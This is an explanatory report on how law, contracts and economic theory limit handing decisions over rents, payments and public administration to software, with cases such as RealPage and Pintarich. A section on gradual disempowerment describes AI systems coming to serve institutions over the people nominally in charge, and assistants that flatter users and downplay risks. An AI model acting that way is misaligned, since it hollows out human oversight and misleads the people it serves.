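# Legal and institutional limits on letting automated systems run infrastructure, housing and finance

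## Ownership, execution and the final decision

Statutes, contracts and supervisory arrangements limit how far software may run an activity for the people who own it or answer for it. Power grids, rental housing and finance all depend on such software. Control programs balance grids from second to second, pricing programs propose rents, and trading programs send orders to exchanges. The utility, landlord or bank keeps the asset and the legal right to decide how to run it. Owners hired managers long before computers existed, and much of property and contract law serves to keep the manager's job separate from the owner's rights. Software adds speed and volume, which raise doubts about whether the person who holds the right to decide can still exercise that right in practice.

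### Three meanings of control

Someone who "controls" a building may own it, run it, or have final authority over how others run it. Ownership is the legal title to the asset and its income. Execution is the daily work of making and carrying out routine decisions, and it is delegated when someone else has set the limits. Final authority is the legal right to set those limits, approve or reverse a decision, and withdraw the delegation.

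A small company that owns a block of 200 rented flats might let software set the asking rents, screen applicants, order repairs and pay suppliers, and employ one property manager to oversee the software.

| Task | What the owner owns | Who executes | Who can reverse, and until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rents | The flats and the rental income | The software posts the asking rent | The owner, until a tenant signs a lease at that rent |
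| Screening applicants | The vacant flat | The software scores the application and sends the answer | The owner, until someone else takes the flat |
| Ordering repairs | The building | The software places the order and a contractor does the work | The owner, until the work starts; after that, only the bill is open to dispute |
| Paying suppliers | The money in the account | The software sends the instruction and the bank moves the money | The owner, until the bank pays; after that, the supplier must agree to a refund or a court must order one |

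The software's actions do not change what the owner owns. Contracts with human managers already work this way. Under one contract in the records of the City of South Bend, Indiana, the manager, called the Agent, gains no ownership interest from the role and may not make structural changes or major alterations without prior direction. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to act by itself towards a goal. It is not an agent in the legal sense, because a legal agent is a person or firm that can agree to act for another and owe duties in return, and software can do neither.

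The owner does not always have the final say, though. USDA Rural Development, which lends for rural housing in the United States, holds the borrower responsible for management but must approve or agree to many management decisions. Under Minnesota Housing's *ARM Management Agreement* (2000), the manager may employ only the staff listed in a budget that both the owner and the state agency have approved. If the 200 flats had a loan on such terms, the owner might need a public body's consent before letting software take over the work.

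How long the owner can still reverse a decision also depends on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI agents, recommends stricter controls on actions that nobody can undo, such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider. By that test, payments need more care than asking rents. Tenant screening is harder to classify. The owner can reverse a refusal at first, but perhaps not a few days later, when the applicant has gone elsewhere and another tenant has moved in. The owner may also never learn that the refusal was wrong, whereas a wrong payment appears on the bank statement.

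### Four degrees of delegation

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice of grading automation by level back to Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. Later scales have fewer levels. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has four, from pure assistance to a system with the human "out of the loop". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five and names each after the user's remaining role, such as collaborator, approver or observer. For questions of law and contract, four degrees are enough: the system advises; it acts after approval; it acts unless vetoed; or it acts within preset limits and a person reviews the result afterwards.

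Suppose the two-bedroom flats have an asking rent of $2,000 a month and the software calculates a new rent of $2,100. If the software only advises, the manager reads the figure and enters whatever rent she chooses. If it acts after approval, it posts the new rent once she clicks to approve it. If it acts unless vetoed, it announces the new rent in the morning and posts it at noon unless she objects first. If it acts within preset limits, with a ceiling of 4% on any daily change, it posts $2,080 at once and she finds the change in a report on Friday.

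The owner has final authority in all four cases but exercises it at different times. With advice or prior approval, the manager uses it on the owner's behalf before the new rent takes effect. With a veto, the manager has a few hours to reject the new rent. With preset limits, the owner uses it by choosing the ceiling in advance, and again on Friday, when somebody reads the report and perhaps lowers the rent or the ceiling. Inaction also has different effects. If the manager falls ill for a week, the rent stays at $2,000 under advice or prior approval but goes up under a veto or preset limits.

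Commercial rent software has offered several of these arrangements in one product. *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) is a US Department of Justice antitrust case against a Texas company that sells pricing software to landlords. According to the complaint, a property manager chose every morning whether to accept the recommended rent, keep the previous day's or override the recommendation. An "auto-accept" function removed that step for recommendations within certain limits, by default a change of 3% a day and 8% a week. Landlords could change the limits or switch the function off. They could also choose partial acceptance, which reduced a recommended 5% rise to 4% if the daily limit was 4%.

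The Department also alleges that RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to switch auto-accept on with limits of 0%, so that it accepted no change, and to work on widening the limits later. If that is right, a landlord could go from approving every rent to approving hardly any by changing one number, without anyone having to consider whether to delegate the rents. RealPage settled with the Department, and a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026, as Dixon reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). The settlement requires no admission of wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. Under its terms, the company may offer auto-accept only if each user sets the limits individually, and it may not impede a user who wants to reject or override a price.

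Advice can weaken a person's control over a decision, even though it looks like the safest of the four because the person still makes the final choice. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates types of automation from levels of it. The types correspond to stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A rent adviser already does the gathering and the analysis. The manager who then picks a rent from its figures has what economists call formal authority, the right to decide, but real authority, or effective control over the choice, may lie with whoever supplies the figures.

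### Four tools for keeping the last word

An owner who lets software carry out actions can keep the final decision by setting limits in advance, approving individual actions, monitoring the software with the ability to stop it, or checking results later in a review backed by liability. Most owners will need more than one of these.

A mandate states in advance which actions a delegate may take, for what amounts, with which counterparties and for how long. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on permissions for AI agents, adds some limits that a computer can enforce. Authority can depend on a condition, expire on a date or require the consent of several people, and a rule can cap how many times one agent may pass it on to another. Human property managers work under comparable mandates. A standard clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Repairs and Maintenance Clause in Contracts* requires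 the manager to get the owner's approval for any single item above a stated sum, and a management contract in the files of the City of Everett, Washington, caps each transaction in the same way.

Both texts make an exception for emergencies. In the Law Insider clause, spending is exempt from the cap if it is needed "in the Manager's opinion" to prevent damage or injury or to keep services running. That wording assumes a manager who can form an opinion. If software sorts the repair requests, it can lift the cap by labeling a request "urgent", so it in effect sets its own limit. A cap on single items also doesn't limit total spending, since ten orders of $450 all pass under a limit of $500. Limits on the pace of change have the same weakness. A rent that rises by the full 8% every week goes from $2,000 to about $2,720 in four weeks without breaching the limit, so an owner who cares about the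 level of the rent has to cap that separately.

Requiring a person to approve each action closes such gaps but takes time. If each of the 200 flats produces one repair order and one invoice a month, the manager faces 400 approvals, or about twenty every working day, in addition to reviewing applicants. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. In high-stakes fields such as health care and critical infrastructure, they would grant permission case by case, with a human's approval where appropriate. For the flats, an agent might pay a regular supplier's usual bill without approval but hold every refusal of an applicant until a person has read it.

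A click of approval is little evidence by itself that a person made the decision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" among the unsolved problems of agents that ask before they take consequential actions. A screen's layout can make the problem worse by making it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it. The Department of Justice alleges that a manager using RealPage's software could accept many recommendations at once but had to reject them one at a time, with a specific business reason for each.

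Monitoring suits work that moves too fast for a person to approve each action. Under this arrangement, known as human oversight, a person watches the system and can intervene. That person needs an override, to reverse or replace an automated action, and a stop function, to halt the system at once. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act provides for both in high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseer can "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and can use a stop button or similar procedure to halt the system in a safe state. A safe state is simple for rents, because yesterday's price stays in place, but takes planning for repairs. If the manager halts the ordering software on a January night, a report of a broken boiler may sit in a queue that nobody reads. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with AI agents that act inside a person's accounts, adds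 that withdrawing authority should cancel the agent's credentials and stop pending actions, while the account itself stays active.

The National Academies' *Supervisory Control Systems* describes operators who monitor automated systems as having "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", with important interventions needed rarely and at unpredictable times. Article 14 calls for overseers to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Whether people can stay alert through months of correct outputs is an empirical question that a legal text cannot settle.

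Reviewing a manager's work afterwards mainly affects later decisions. The contract in the City of Everett's files requires the manager to send a monthly statement of receipts and payments. Housing Opportunities Commission of Montgomery County's *Property Management Agreement* lists criteria for judging the manager, including the accuracy of reports, the speed of response to work orders and departures from the budget. An owner who dislikes the results can narrow or end the manager's mandate, though not always quickly. Enterprise Community Partners' *Sample Rental Housing Property Management Agreement* (2025) has a first term of three years, after which ending it requires ninety days' notice. An owner who wants to stop using software may also have to give its vendor notice under the licence.

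Liability gives the owner a reason to carry out the review. A US rule on subsidised housing, which FindLaw reproduces, lets an owner pay another firm to do the management, but the contract "shall not shift any of the owner's responsibilities or obligations". Monterose (2026), in *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*, reported that a federal judge in Tennessee had given final approval to settlements worth about $360 million with renters who accused dozens of corporate landlords of using RealPage's software to fix prices. A settlement does not prove wrongdoing, but the sum is large enough to make other landlords read their reports. The money comes too late to return a flat to renters who moved away because of the price.

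### What each kind of evidence can answer

Statutes, contracts and court rulings establish what an owner may delegate and who is responsible for the result, but not what happens in practice. For example, the rule on subsidised housing keeps the owner responsible, but it does not show whether owners read what their managers send them.

Records of systems in daily use give more direct evidence of practice. According to the RealPage complaint, landlords' final prices for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023 were within 1% of the recommendation in 40 to 50% of cases, and within 5% in more than 85%. These are a plaintiff's figures, and even if accurate, they don't show whether managers examined each recommendation and mostly agreed or accepted the recommendations without reviewing them.

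Telling those two managers apart requires looking at cases where the recommendation was wrong. Investigations of failures can trace one mistake through every person who might have caught it, but because they start from disasters, they seldom record the times a supervisor stepped in and prevented one. In an experiment, researchers can plant errors and count how many the supervisors find. The count is useful only to the extent that the test resembles the job, and an hour in a laboratory is not much like a manager's third year with the same software.

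## Economic theory: why the right to decide can become empty

Economists studied the gap between formal and real authority in companies long before landlords began using pricing software. Shareholders, boards and executives hold rights over decisions that someone below them understands better, and economic models help explain when such a right still affects the outcome. The models describe people, so only some of their conclusions apply to software.

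### Splitting proposals from approval

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) asks how organisations survive when the people who make the important decisions don't bear most of the resulting gains and losses. It divides a decision into four steps. Initiation is drawing up a proposal, ratification is choosing which proposals go ahead, implementation is carrying them out, and monitoring is measuring the results and rewarding people accordingly. The same people usually initiate and implement, so the paper groups those two steps as decision management. It groups ratification and monitoring as decision control.

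Fama and Jensen hypothesise that when managers don't bear the results of their decisions, surviving organisations give management and control to different people. In a large company, shareholders bear the residual risk because they receive whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else. Executives propose and carry out plans, while a board ratifies the major ones and can dismiss the executives. Fama and Jensen find similar arrangements in large partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofit organisations. Accountants apply the same principle on a smaller scale when they recommend that a clerk who sends out bills not also record customers' payments.

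The drawback of this split is that whoever ratifies a proposal usually knows less about it than whoever drew it up. In a small firm, one or two people may have all the relevant knowledge. It is then more efficient to let them both manage and control decisions, provided that they also own the firm and so bear the losses from their own mistakes. In a large firm, the knowledge is spread among many people, and the board has to collect it. Fama and Jensen expect a board to hear from several top managers about one another's proposals, and from junior staff about the managers.

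Pricing software doesn't fit this scheme neatly. A program that recommends rents and posts them once the manager agrees handles decision management, while she keeps decision control. With auto-accept switched on, the program also ratifies its own proposals within the set limits. Combining the two roles can work in a small firm because its decision-makers bear the losses from their mistakes, but software can't lose money, and a vendor on a fixed fee loses little. The manager may also lack the variety of sources a board has, if every figure she sees comes from the program she has to check.

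Fama and Jensen restrict their theory to private organisations based on voluntary contracts, which leaves out public agencies. They also argue that an arrangement that lasts must deliver what customers want at a low price. A landlord's arrangement could do that even if nobody ever read a proposal before approving it.

### Ownership as the right to settle what a contract leaves open

The right to approve or refuse often comes from owning something. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) starts from the difficulty of listing every decision in a contract. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, then learns that a second print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't mention further runs, the owner of the press decides whether to print. Grossman and Hart use the term "residual rights of control" for rights to decide whatever the contract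 leaves open, and define ownership as the purchase of these rights.

A landlord who licenses pricing software holds the residual rights over the flats, but the vendor holds them over the software. If a flood closes half the neighbourhood and the licence has no clause on emergencies, the landlord decides what happens to the rents, but the vendor decides whether to retrain the pricing model.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership solely as the power to exclude others from an asset. An employer who owns the machines can dismiss one worker and keep the machines and the other workers, whereas a customer of an outside firm can only stop dealing with the whole firm. By the same reasoning, a landlord who dislikes how licensed software screens applicants can cancel the licence but can't replace the faulty component unless the contract allows it.

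The power to exclude also affects whose interests people serve. In Hart and Moore's example, a yacht's chef could spend 100 on learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to a tycoon, the only possible customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later share the 240 with both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal split would give him 80, less than the 100 he would spend, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with him and receives 120, so he learns it. Similarly, software engineers who maintain a vendor's pricing model work on the landlord's rents, but their future access to the model depends on the vendor.

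These theories specify who has the right to decide, but they assume away most of the reasons why that person might be unable to exercise it. Grossman and Hart assume that both parties have the same information and can renegotiate at no cost. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* objects that such models implicitly treat residual rights as perfectly enforced, although measuring and enforcing them costs money in practice.

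### When the agent decides in effect

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) drops the assumption of equal information. In its model, a principal who holds formal authority and an agent who works for her choose among at least three projects that look identical until someone investigates. The principal's favourite would earn her a profit of B, and the agent's favourite would bring him a private benefit of b, such as easier work or a better career. Through effort, the principal has a probability E of learning what every project would yield, and otherwise learns nothing. The same is true of the agent, with probability e. Some projects are so bad that neither would choose a project without information.

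If the principal is informed, she chooses her favourite option, whatever the agent proposes. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because she expects some profit from it and can't identify anything better. If neither is informed, they do nothing. So if the principal is informed with probability E and the agent with probability e, the agent in effect makes the choice with probability (1 − E)e, even though the principal can always overrule him.

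Suppose a human reviewer understands 5% of the cases that reach her, and an automated system has the information it needs in 98%. If the two probabilities are independent, the cases divide like this:

| Reviewer informed | System informed | Share of cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4.9% | The reviewer's choice |
| Yes | No | 0.1% | The reviewer's choice |
| No | Yes | 93.1% | The system's proposal |
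| No | No | 1.9% | No action |

Although the reviewer may veto everything, the system in effect decides about 93% of cases (0.95 × 0.98), those where it is informed and she is not. Her veto can change the outcome only in the 4.9% of cases where both are informed.

How much this costs the owner depends on congruence, the degree to which the agent's favourite also suits the principal. Aghion and Tirole write it as α, the fraction of B that she can expect when the agent gets his way. Her expected payoff is

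u_P = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E),

where g_P(E) is the cost of her own investigation. Let B be $100 and leave that cost aside. With α at 0.95, she earns about $93 per case, and with α at 0.5 about $52. The system decides 93% of the cases either way, so an owner can lose nearly all real authority and hardly any money. In a simple version of the model, α is the probability that both sides prefer the same project. At 0.95, the veto changes the outcome in 5% of that 4.9%, or about one case in 400.

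Congruence also affects how much the principal investigates. She investigates until the marginal cost equals (1 − αe)B, the gain from understanding a case instead of leaving it to the agent. With α at 0.95, that gain is $43 if the system is informed in 60% of cases, but only about $7 if it is informed in 98%. As the system improves, a manager who spends her own time checking has less reason to check, even though she keeps the right to overrule it.

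High volume and time pressure also make a principal's review less thorough. In one extension of the model, a principal with several subordinates has to divide her attention among them, so she is less likely to understand any one project. The property manager with 400 approvals a month has this problem. In another extension, the principal can delay a product while she investigates, but she investigates less thoroughly when the product will have a short life on the market. Anyone who supervises a trading program is similarly short of time.

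The assumptions behind the 93% often fail for software. An uninformed agent in the model admits his ignorance, but a pricing program may produce a figure even without good data, and the reviewer then approves guesses as well. The principal in the model also knows whether she is informed, but a manager with automation bias may believe she has understood a case when she has only read the recommendation. On the other hand, her 5% might include every case in which the system lacks information, which would make her more useful than the figure suggests. The 5% is invented, and only tests of real reviewers can replace it with a measured figure.

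In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, an uninformed principal's authority is wholly ineffective only because she would rather accept the agent's favourite project than do nothing. They add that if one of the projects he might favour would lose her money, and he can prove what each project yields, she can withhold approval until he shows that his proposal isn't the harmful one. Similarly, a manager who can't judge whether a boiler needs replacing could refuse to pay until the software produces an engineer's report and a matching invoice.

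### Why closer checking can backfire

A principal who checks more to regain her authority can end up worse off when her agent is human. The agent investigates until the marginal cost of his effort equals (1 − E)b, so a higher E gives him less reason to look for projects that she may overrule. Suppose, for illustration, that his effort is e = 1 − E, α is 0.9 and B is $100. If the principal understands 10% of cases, the agent is informed in 90%, and her payoff before the cost of checking is $82.90. If she understands 50%, he is informed in only 50%, and her payoff falls to $72.50. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best to overload its bosses somewhat, because a boss who is too busy to interfere can credibly promise not to.

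In economists' monitoring models, closer checking makes the agent behave better. These models apply when both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion. Confirming that a payment went to an approved supplier is monitoring in this sense. Reviewing a choice among three contractors is closer to Aghion and Tirole's problem, because nobody knows which would do the best job until somebody investigates.

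Software doesn't lose motivation when a manager overrules it, so an owner can check it more closely than she could check a person. Its vendor might still invest less in recommendations that customers routinely discard, and may also have reasons to keep customers uninformed. In another extension of the model, the agent can give the principal information that makes her investigation easier. He gains from this only if he keeps more than a fraction e of his own benefit when she gets her way. When e is 0.98, hardly any agent would volunteer the information, and a vendor in that position would explain its model only if a contract or a law required it.

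A count of vetoes doesn't show who has real authority either. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often principals overrule their agents, but they warn that an agent who expects a refusal may not make the proposal. Similarly, a landlord who rejects few of her software's recommendations may have set it up so well that it no longer recommends what she would reject.

### Many reasonable delegations

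Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend the problem from a single principal to a whole society. They argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power or making a sudden leap in ability, and they call this process gradual disempowerment. People influence these systems through explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice, and also because the systems need them. For example, a government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to look after them. As AI replaces human labour and judgment, both kinds of influence could weaken. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to speed up losses in the others, and they think the result could be permanent.

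Each decision to delegate to an automated system may make sense to the person who makes it. A landlord who insists on reading every recommendation pays for staff that her competitors do without, so she has reason to stop. If the lenders and the city's housing office also automate, a manager who wants to set a lower rent may find that the lender's software flags it as a risk and that no colleague remembers how to set rents by hand. This situation results from the choices of many parties, so no single owner can undo it by changing her own settings.

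This argument describes what could happen and is not based on a measured rate of decline. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and other writers on gradual scenarios, for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, delegation might stop while people could still do the work themselves.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on an online forum, replies that people would still own capital and receive the income from it even if nobody earned wages, and that governments could tax anything AI systems earned. Leaders of states and companies would keep their formal powers and could ask truthful AI advisers what was likely to happen. Only a few of these leaders would need to cooperate to prevent disempowerment, and they would have time to respond because the process is gradual. The notes concede that most people might lose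 influence to a small elite, but count that as a concentration of power among humans. They also question whether handing decisions to AI is a loss if the AI is competent and well aligned, meaning that it pursues what people actually want.

In the comment thread *Also very rough response*, one of the paper's authors replied that formal power need not remain real power. Britain still collects customs duties in the king's name, through a body whose predecessors go back to about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in the duties and could spend the money, but the present king has neither power in practice. Another commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their powers quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The customs example shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but it is poor evidence that this happens without anyone noticing.

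The two sides disagree most about whom the systems would serve. The paper predicts that an institution's AI will serve the institution, not the person nominally in charge. The notes ask why that person wouldn't see the problem coming and change the system's goals. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they disagree about E, the probability that the person in charge is informed. A truthful adviser would raise E, but the adviser is also an agent, so a leader who can't check its advice has the same problem.

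Better monitoring tools would help for the same reason. If they raised the share of cases the reviewer understands from 5% to 30%, the share the system effectively decides would fall from 93% to about 69%. Her veto could then matter in 29% of cases.

Competition between providers is a less certain safeguard. A landlord who can switch vendors is in a stronger position than one who can't. One commenter in the thread also argued that content favouring human interests could win an audience with only 1% of the funding, if people found it more appealing. But *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also sets out the strongest case for the view it rejects. In that scenario, about 20 leading AI companies exist and hundreds of firms adapt their products. Customers come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, and vendors compete to supply such assistants.

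The power to revoke is most valuable when one person can use it alone and at low cost. Fama and Jensen point out that an investor in a mutual fund can withdraw her money on demand, which takes assets out of the managers' control, while shareholders who want to replace a company's managers need a takeover or a contested vote. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the agent acts without approval and the principal can stop him afterwards at a cost. The principal does so only when the stakes are higher than that cost. A landlord who has dismissed the staff who set rents by hand will pay more to switch off the software, so she will tolerate larger errors before doing so.

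## Public law: when government may hand a decision to a machine

A landlord may let whomever she likes make almost any decision about her flats, but a public official has less freedom because her power comes from a statute that usually names who holds it. Lawyers in the English tradition express this limit in the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* ("a delegate may not delegate"). When Parliament gives a power to a minister or an agency, it is delegating that power, and the recipient may not pass it on without permission. Applied strictly, this non-delegation rule would stop most government work, since no minister can settle every tax bill in person.

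### Officials who act in a minister's name

In 1943 the owners of an English factory relied on the maxim against delegation to resist a wartime requisition. The regulations gave the power to the minister, but an official in the Ministry of Works and Planning had made the order. According to *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants*, a summary of the case, the court in *Carltona* held that no delegation had taken place, because in law the official's act was the minister's own. Lord Greene reasoned that ministries had requisitioned property thousands of times, and that nobody could suppose the minister had to consider each case himself. He added that the minister had to answer to Parliament for whatever officials did under his authority, including any choice to give important work to someone too junior.

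Courts don't extend the *Carltona* principle to every power. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled on the British government's detention of Gerry Adams without trial in Northern Ireland in the 1970s. It held that the Secretary of State should have considered the detention personally instead of leaving it to a junior minister. Daly's *Escape from Carltona?* lists the three factors the court examined: the framework of the legislation, the wording of the relevant provisions and the gravity of the consequences. Daly expects the ruling to have little effect on other cases. Even so, the gravity of a power could presumably also prevent a minister from leaving a decision to a computer.

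A statute can also require a minister to act in person. Administrative Law Matters' *Personal Ministerial Powers, Delegation and Soft Law* discusses *Davis*, a 2023 Australian case about such a power. Officials screened requests for the immigration minister to intervene in visa cases and passed on only those that met his written instructions. The High Court held that they had exceeded their authority, because they were judging the public interest in his place when they decided that a request didn't deserve his attention. Software that selects which applications an official sees could meet the same objection.

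### Whether the principle reaches software

Lord Greene's first reason, the volume of decisions, applies to software at least as well as to clerks, since volume is a common reason to automate. His second, that the minister answers to Parliament, applies only in part. A minister can answer for choosing a bad program, just as for choosing a bad official. But the principle also relies on experienced officials, who can recognise an unusual case and refer it to a superior. A program refers an unusual case only if somebody designed it to detect that kind of case.

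Sales (2024), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, argued in a conference speech, *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, that one cannot assume that *Carltona* covers an automated system, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person permits "delegation" to a machine. Legislators often didn't have automation in mind when they wrote the statutes. He sees little difficulty when an official uses a program to help her decide. But if the program decides alone, or a person supervises it without taking part in individual cases, he thinks the public body must first ask whether it has the legal power to work this way.

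Older cases on discretion help with the arrangements in between. Sales cites one in which the Home Secretary acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice and made no decision of his own. He cites another for the principle that an authority may apply a general policy as long as it doesn't refuse to listen at all. An official with discretion has to consider the individual case. Sales concludes that automated help could be lawful if the official can show that she exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the result, and considered all the relevant data.

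That standard is hard to meet at high volume. An officer who handles 80 benefit claims in an eight-hour day has six minutes to review each claimant's file and whatever else the program used. Sales also suggests that if an authority can't explain how its system works, courts may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and require an official to make it again. These are a judge's views in a lecture, not a ruling, but public bodies can use them to prepare for questions they might face in court.

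Parliament can remove the doubt by statute, as it did for welfare benefits. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make decisions for the Secretary of State if an officer is responsible for its operation. This means the officer need not have looked at any particular claim. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, notes that the Act long predates the widespread use of AI and warns that a lack of human oversight may still amount to unlawful delegation.

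Most public bodies have no such clause to rely on. According to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*, the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, says that no specific legal framework governs automated decisions by public bodies and that judicial review is "not well-suited" to scrutinising them. Its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes a project on the subject. New Zealand's justice minister asked for a similar review in April 2026, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026).

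### A letter that nobody read

An Australian tax dispute, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (Federal Court of Australia, 2018), raised the question of whether an agency can make a decision that none of its staff has made. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest on late tax. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. After speaking to both men, an officer named Celantano keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. The computer system produced a letter, which the office posted without Celantano reading it.

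In the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, which it described as a payout figure that included interest. Pintarich gave a copy to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In 2016 the office told him that it would cancel only a very small part of the interest. He went to court over about A$318,000, arguing that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest and could not use it again.

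All three appeal judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the lump sum would settle Pintarich's whole debt, but he lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision to cancel the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expressed it. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the office considered the request. He also believed, wrongly, that he needed a senior colleague's approval to cancel more than A$75,000.

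Justice Kerr, who dissented, compared the letter to one that an officer dictates, a typist gets wrong and the officer signs without checking. Nobody would let the agency disown such a letter. Celantano had the authority to decide, was dealing with the request and deliberately caused the letter to be sent. Kerr would ask whether the agency acted within its normal practices and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. A letter from the tax office about a taxpayer's own request would pass that test, while a tax demand from a dog catcher would fail. He also thought that the expectation of a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since some Australian departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

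The majority's rule protects final authority in one respect, because a computer can't commit the agency to giving up A$318,000 if no official chose to do so. But it disadvantages the recipient, who can't tell from the letter what the officer was thinking. The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair, but said that a mismatch between a letter and the officer's thinking was unlikely to arise often, and that an agency would usually need evidence to prove one. Kerr doubted that such mismatches would stay rare as officials came to depend more on automated systems.

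The rule might sometimes help citizens too. If a computer refuses an application that no official has considered, the applicant could argue that the agency has made no decision and still owes her one. She would have trouble proving that no official considered it, though, because the agency holds the records.

*Pintarich* also leaves open whether officials who choose the rules of a decision-making program have thereby done their thinking in advance. The court didn't have to answer that, because nobody had programmed the system to decide on interest. Sales offers courts an argument of this kind, that an authority that chooses to use an algorithm itself makes every decision that follows. A similar case with different pleadings might also end differently. Pintarich's lawyers raised contract law and the unfairness of going back on a promise too late for the court to consider either, and the tax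 office chose not to argue that it had made a decision by mistake and could treat it as invalid.

Legislatures can avoid the problem by providing that a computer's output counts as a decision of an official or agency. Kerr cited section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 as an example. Such a deeming clause extends the legal fiction in *Carltona* from officials to machines. An applicant can rely on an approval or challenge a refusal even if no person considered it, and the agency can't disown the decision because software made it. But automation can repeat one error across thousands of cases. Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for raising welfare debts, repeated an unlawful method of calculation in this way. A deeming clause would make each wrong result an official decision until somebody overturned it, and wouldn't by itself require anyone to check the results.

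### Approval "regardless of how freely given"

American courts apply a separate rule when the government relies on private parties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), the government may not give a private person or firm unsupervised government power. It may use a private party's help if that party is subordinate to a federal agency that supervises the work.

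Two Supreme Court cases about coal outline when government may delegate regulatory power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), a statute fixed miners' wages and hours on the basis of agreements between the largest producers and the mine workers in each district. The Court struck it down because private businesses would be regulating their competitors. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices. The producers still had an interest in high prices, but a federal commission could approve, disapprove or modify their proposals, and the Court upheld the arrangement.

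*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) addressed how closely an agency must review a private party's work. American telecommunications carriers pay into a fund that makes services affordable across the country. A private nonprofit company runs the fund for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and prepares the estimates from which the FCC calculates each carrier's payment. The challengers argued that the FCC rubber-stamped this work. The Supreme Court held that it is enough if the private party's recommendations cannot take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

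If the company replaced its analysts with a program, and an FCC official approved every estimate without opening it, the arrangement would still pass the test as the Court worded it. The test requires the official to have formal authority, the right to refuse, but doesn't require her to understand what she approves. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the probability that the official is informed could be zero, which would leave real authority with the program.

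The ruling does not establish that officials may approve machine output unread, because the case was not about software. The FCC could also do more than say yes, since it appointed the company's board, approved its budget, and could revise its estimates. In addition, the private non-delegation rule covers only whether government may set up such an arrangement with a private party. An official who approves a harmful decision unread may break other rules, such as the constitutional guarantee of due process. The English cases on rubber stamps concern whether the official used her discretion at all, and an unread approval would probably fail that test.

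It is also unclear when the American rule would apply to software. The rule covers private persons and organisations, and a program is neither. If an agency's own staff wrote the program, no private party would be involved. If a contractor wrote it and kept control of its updates, a challenger could argue that the contractor was exercising the power through the program.

### Penalties first, review later

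The coal boards and the fund's administrator could only propose. The harder cases involve private bodies that act first and face review afterwards, much like software that acts within preset limits. One example is the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation supervised by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It proposes rules on doping and track safety in American thoroughbred racing and helps enforce them. It can open investigations, impose fines and sue in federal court. After *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court sent several disputes over the Authority back to the lower courts.

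The Congressional Research Service reports that two appeals courts then reached opposite conclusions about enforcement. The Fifth Circuit found the arrangement unconstitutional because it considered the FTC's "tail-end" review too weak to make the Authority subordinate to the FTC. The statute lets the Authority investigate and charge people without the FTC's approval. The FTC can reverse a penalty later, but the penalty applies at once unless a judge or the FTC suspends it. Someone under investigation might therefore settle before any public official has looked at the case.

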